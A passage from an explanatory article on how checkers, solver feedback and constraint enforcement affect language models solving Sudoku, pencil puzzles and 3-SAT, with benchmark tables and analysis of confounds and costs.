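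This effect was large for the small Qwen model that learned to fill in Sudoku grids without written reasoning. It solved 56% of puzzles with 16 blank cells in a single attempt. If its attempts had been independent, three would have solved 91% of the puzzles and 32 would have solved practically all of them, but 32 attempts solved only 72%. A reasoning model's attempts probably vary more, because it can take a different route each time, but none of these studies measured repeated attempts by the October 2026 models.

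Attempts can also depend on each other directly, because the model may copy its earlier mistakes if the program keeps failed attempts in the conversation. If the program deletes those attempts, the model has no record of its mistakes and may repeat them.

3-SAT poses a further problem because an unsatisfiable formula has no assignment for the checker to accept. Suppose half of a set of formulas are satisfiable, and the model solves each of those with probability 54% per attempt. After three failed attempts on a formula, there is still a 9% chance that it has a solution. More failures would reduce that chance but never prove the formula unsatisfiable.

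### Three hundred pencil puzzles

Pencil Puzzle Bench is the largest test of a checking loop on this kind of problem. Waugh started with 62,231 puzzles of 94 types from a Japanese puzzle community, whose members share puzzles but rarely publish the solutions. A SAT-based solver confirmed that each puzzle has exactly one solution. The benchmark uses 300 of them, 15 from each of 20 types. The types include Sudoku and Norinori, in which the player shades two cells in every region so that each shaded cell touches exactly one other shaded cell.

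Waugh tested 51 models in two ways. In the direct test, the model had to return a full list of moves in one answer. In the test Waugh calls agentic, the model could make one or more moves, see the new board, ask for a check, and reset the puzzle. The check showed a broken rule and its location, such as a repeated digit in a row. If the model stopped too early, the program prompted it to continue.

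Most models tried only 30 puzzles in the agentic test, all from four types. Three leading models tried 84 puzzles covering all 20 types:

| Model | Direct (300 puzzles) | Agentic | Agentic puzzles | Cost per agentic attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, maximum effort | 27.0% | 56.0% | 84 | $9.74 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 20.7% | 36.7% | 30 | $7.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 27.3% | 33.3% | 84 | $6.24 |
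| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 33.3% | 84 | $14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 0.3% | 30.0% | 30 | $10.89 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.3% | 0.0% | 30 | $0.61 |

The two percentages in each row come from different sets of puzzles, so a fair comparison uses only the puzzles that a model tried both ways. On those puzzles, GPT-5.2 at maximum effort rose from 20.2% to 56.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking rose from 28.6% to 33.3%. Claude's gain is only four puzzles, which could easily be luck. Without extended thinking, Claude went from solving none of 30 puzzles to solving nine.

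The loop didn't help every model. Of the 48 models that Waugh tested this way, 21 solved nothing, including GPT-5.2 without reasoning, though two of the 21 never completed a run. A model still has to propose good moves and use the feedback on its errors.

Technical failures make the large gain for GPT-5.2 harder to interpret. In the direct test at maximum effort, 132 of its 300 requests failed before returning anything, and Waugh counted these as misses. Of the 168 answers that arrived, 81 (48%) were right. The failures came after one to four hours, which suggests a time limit on the server. The agentic test splits the work into many shorter requests, so part of the gain may come from avoiding that limit, although 29 of the 84 agentic attempts also failed. For Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, 33 of the 84 agentic attempts failed, so its small gain may be an underestimate.

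In the agentic test, the model gets an up-to-date drawing of the board, a list of broken rules, the chance to start over, and usually much more computation. Waugh didn't test these separately, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the checker.

All this takes time. The median agentic attempt had 29 turns and lasted 17 minutes, and the longest had 1,221 turns. At least one attempt ran for 14.3 hours. Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), the release page for the benchmark, describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 214 tool calls and reset the board 62 times before it solved a puzzle. At maximum effort, GPT-5.2 cost about $17 per solved puzzle in the agentic test, compared with about $14 in the direct one. GPT-4o cost about $56 per agentic attempt and solved nothing. (The true costs are higher, because the records leave out some of the tokens from runs that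 crashed.)

About half of the puzzles were not solved by any model in either test, which is further evidence against treating 56% as a chance that applies to each puzzle. Even on Sudoku, the best model solved only five of 15 puzzles. The number of moves in the solution explained only about 9% of the variation in solve rates. The compressibility of the move list, measured with a standard compression program, explained about 39%, so puzzles with repetitive solutions tended to be easier for the models.

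These models are from early 2026 or before, and the October 2026 results on Sudoku-Extreme suggest that newer ones would score higher.

### Feedback from a solver on pictures of Sudokus

Rule checks like these show which entries clash, but not which of them is wrong. Orvalho, Alenyà and Manyà (2026), in *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku*, tested stronger feedback. They showed models pictures of 200 ordinary Sudokus, half easy and half harder, and used a solver to judge the answers.

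The solver works on partial MaxSAT, a variant of SAT in which a solution must satisfy every "hard" clause and as many "soft" clauses as possible. The rules of Sudoku are hard clauses, and each digit the model proposes is a soft clause. The solver therefore finds the largest set of proposed digits that can appear together in a valid grid and rejects the rest.

The models worked either one digit at a time or on the whole board. After a mistake they received one of two kinds of feedback. The basic kind said only that the answer was wrong. The detailed kind also listed the conflicting digits and marked their cells in red on the picture. These are the numbers of puzzles solved out of 200:

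| Model | One digit, basic | One digit, detailed | Whole board, basic | Whole board, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 | 44 | 45 | 73 |
| Molmo2 | 5 | 11 | 17 | 28 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 | 6 | 10 | 13 |

Detailed feedback clearly helped GPT-5.5, including on the harder puzzles, where its whole-board score rose from 10 to 21. Qwen3-VL's gain of three whole boards could be due to chance. All the runs allowed further attempts after a mistake, so the comparison measures the benefit of detailed feedback over a plain rejection, not the benefit of adding a checker to a single attempt.

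These results differ from those of Stechly and colleagues, where a plain rejection gave most of the benefit. One likely reason is that the solver's feedback contains more information. Each puzzle has only one solution, so if the hard clauses include the clues, the solver accepts exactly the digits that match that solution. Its feedback therefore shows which cells are correct, not only conflicts such as two 5s in the same row.

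With feedback that strong, the task requires no skill at Sudoku. A program could put a 1 in every empty cell, keep the ones the solver accepts, put a 2 in the remaining cells, and so on. It would finish every puzzle within nine rounds. GPT-5.5 used the same information much less effectively, solving 73 of 200 puzzles.

Some of its failures may come from misreading the pictures, and others from the 30-minute limit per puzzle. Orvalho and colleagues also ended a run when the model had proposed the same wrong placement ten times. They needed this rule because models can repeat a mistake even after a program has rejected it, which is another reason not to treat attempts as independent.

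The solver can complete all 200 puzzles by itself in a few seconds. Orvalho and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to study the feedback, not compete with solvers. Their experiment is useful evidence about how well models respond to corrections, but the method isn't a good way to solve Sudokus.

### When the rules already fix the answer

A program can also enforce the constraints while the model produces its answer. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains*, did this with diffusion language models, which start with blank positions and can fill them in any order. At each step, the model scores every possible value for every position. Normally it would then fill each position separately, which can produce a combination that breaks a rule even though each value looks plausible.

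Su and Zhang's program instead looks for the best combination that obeys all the rules. If $u_i(x_i)$ is the model's score for the value $x_i$ in position $i$, the program finds

$$\hat{x} = \underset{x \text{ obeys every rule}}{\arg\max} \; \sum_i u_i(x_i).$$

It then fixes the values the model is most confident about and repeats the process for the others.

In a test on 900 Sudokus of size 4×4, two models solved 27% and 34% when the program enforced only the clues and the use of digits from 1 to 4. When it enforced all the rules, both solved 100%.

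Su and Zhang then replaced the models' scores with equal scores for every digit, and the program still solved all 900 puzzles. Each puzzle has only one solution, so only one $x$ in the formula obeys every rule, and it is the maximum whatever the scores are. The jump from 27% to 100% therefore came from the program, but without this control it would look like a large improvement in the models' reasoning.

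The program isn't a particularly good Sudoku solver. It stores tables of value combinations, and the largest table for a 4×4 grid has up to $4^{10}$ entries, about a million, which is also Su and Zhang's limit. For an empty 9×9 grid, a table covering the nine cells of one row would take $9^9$ entries, or about 387 million. Clues would shrink the tables, but an ordinary solver doesn't need such tables at all.

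The model matters when many answers obey the rules but only some are what the user wants. In another of Su and Zhang's tasks, the model must write a short data record that names two users and an action involving them. The rules allow 2,160 records, but only two fit the instructions, so a random valid record is right 0.09% of the time. LLaDA-8B got 41% right with the rules enforced, and 92% when the program also had it score each of its eight highest-rated valid records in full. Dream-7B, the other model, got none right either way.

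LLaDA-8B did much worse on arithmetic. In a version of Countdown, enforcing the form of an expression still left the model to choose which numbers to combine, and only one of the 96 expressions with the right form reached the target. Even if a perfect judge could choose from eight valid proposals, Dream-7B would succeed 6.6% of the time and LLaDA-8B 16.0%, compared with about 8% for eight random guesses.

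### A solver as the fallback

Kong and colleagues combine the loop with a solver in a design called Proposer-Verifier-Solver:

1. A neural network proposes a complete solution.
2. A checker tests it. If it obeys every constraint, the program returns it.
3. If not, the checker lists the specific violations, such as two 5s in row 3, and the network tries again.
4. After a fixed number of failures, a complete solver takes over and either finds a solution or proves that there is none.

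The program can therefore return only an answer that has passed the check or come from the solver. It never returns an invalid grid, however bad the network is. As with any complete solver, the guarantee doesn't cover speed.

Kong and colleagues compare this with letting a language model decide when to call a solver. The model may then answer without calling it, translate the problem wrongly, or ignore the result. Their design prevents the model from skipping the solver or ignoring its result, because the surrounding program always runs the check and the model can't overrule it. A wrong translation can still go undetected, because the checker and the solver both work from the same constraints.

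The harder question is why the network should go first. Let $t_P$ be the time for a proposal, $t_V$ for a check and $t_S$ for the solver, and let $q$ be the share of proposals that pass. With one proposal per problem, the average time is

$$t_P + t_V + (1-q)\,t_S,$$

while the solver alone takes $t_S$. The proposal saves time only if

$$q > \frac{t_P + t_V}{t_S}.$$

Kong and colleagues report that a neural proposal for a Sudoku takes about 10 milliseconds and a check takes less than a microsecond. The solver Tdoku needs about 42 microseconds for the hardest puzzles. The right-hand side is then about 240, but $q$ can't be more than 1, so even a network that was always right would make the system hundreds of times slower than Tdoku alone.

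They call AKOrN, a specialized network that solves 89.5% of the puzzles, the "fast neural path", and say the solver is needed only for the other 10.5%. For Sudoku, however, the solver is faster than the network. The 10-millisecond figure also understates the network's time, since AKOrN reached 89.5% by making 4,096 attempts at each puzzle. A language model that writes thousands of tokens is slower still.

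The same formula gives a very different result when the solver is slow. If the solver takes an hour and a proposal takes a minute, the network saves time when more than one in 60 proposals passes. That could happen in scheduling or routing. Kong and colleagues cite delivery routes with time windows, where one neural method produced invalid routes 38% of the time and a newer one, which revises its routes in up to ten rounds, did so 0.03% of the time. The methods differ in other ways too, so the revisions may not explain the whole improvement. The approach looks less promising for 3-SAT, because formulas that take a modern solver an hour are usually far larger than the 50-variable ones that GPT-5 struggled with.

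A network can also predict which variable the solver should try next, instead of proposing complete solutions. As with other heuristics, bad predictions only slow the search.

When a Sudoku is in a photograph, a model's useful job is to read the digits. Kong and colleagues describe a system, NeurASP, in which a neural network does only that and a solver completes the grid. After training on 25 examples, every grid the system produced obeyed the rules for the digits the network had read. The network can still misread a clue, and the solver will then solve the wrong puzzle or report that there is no solution.
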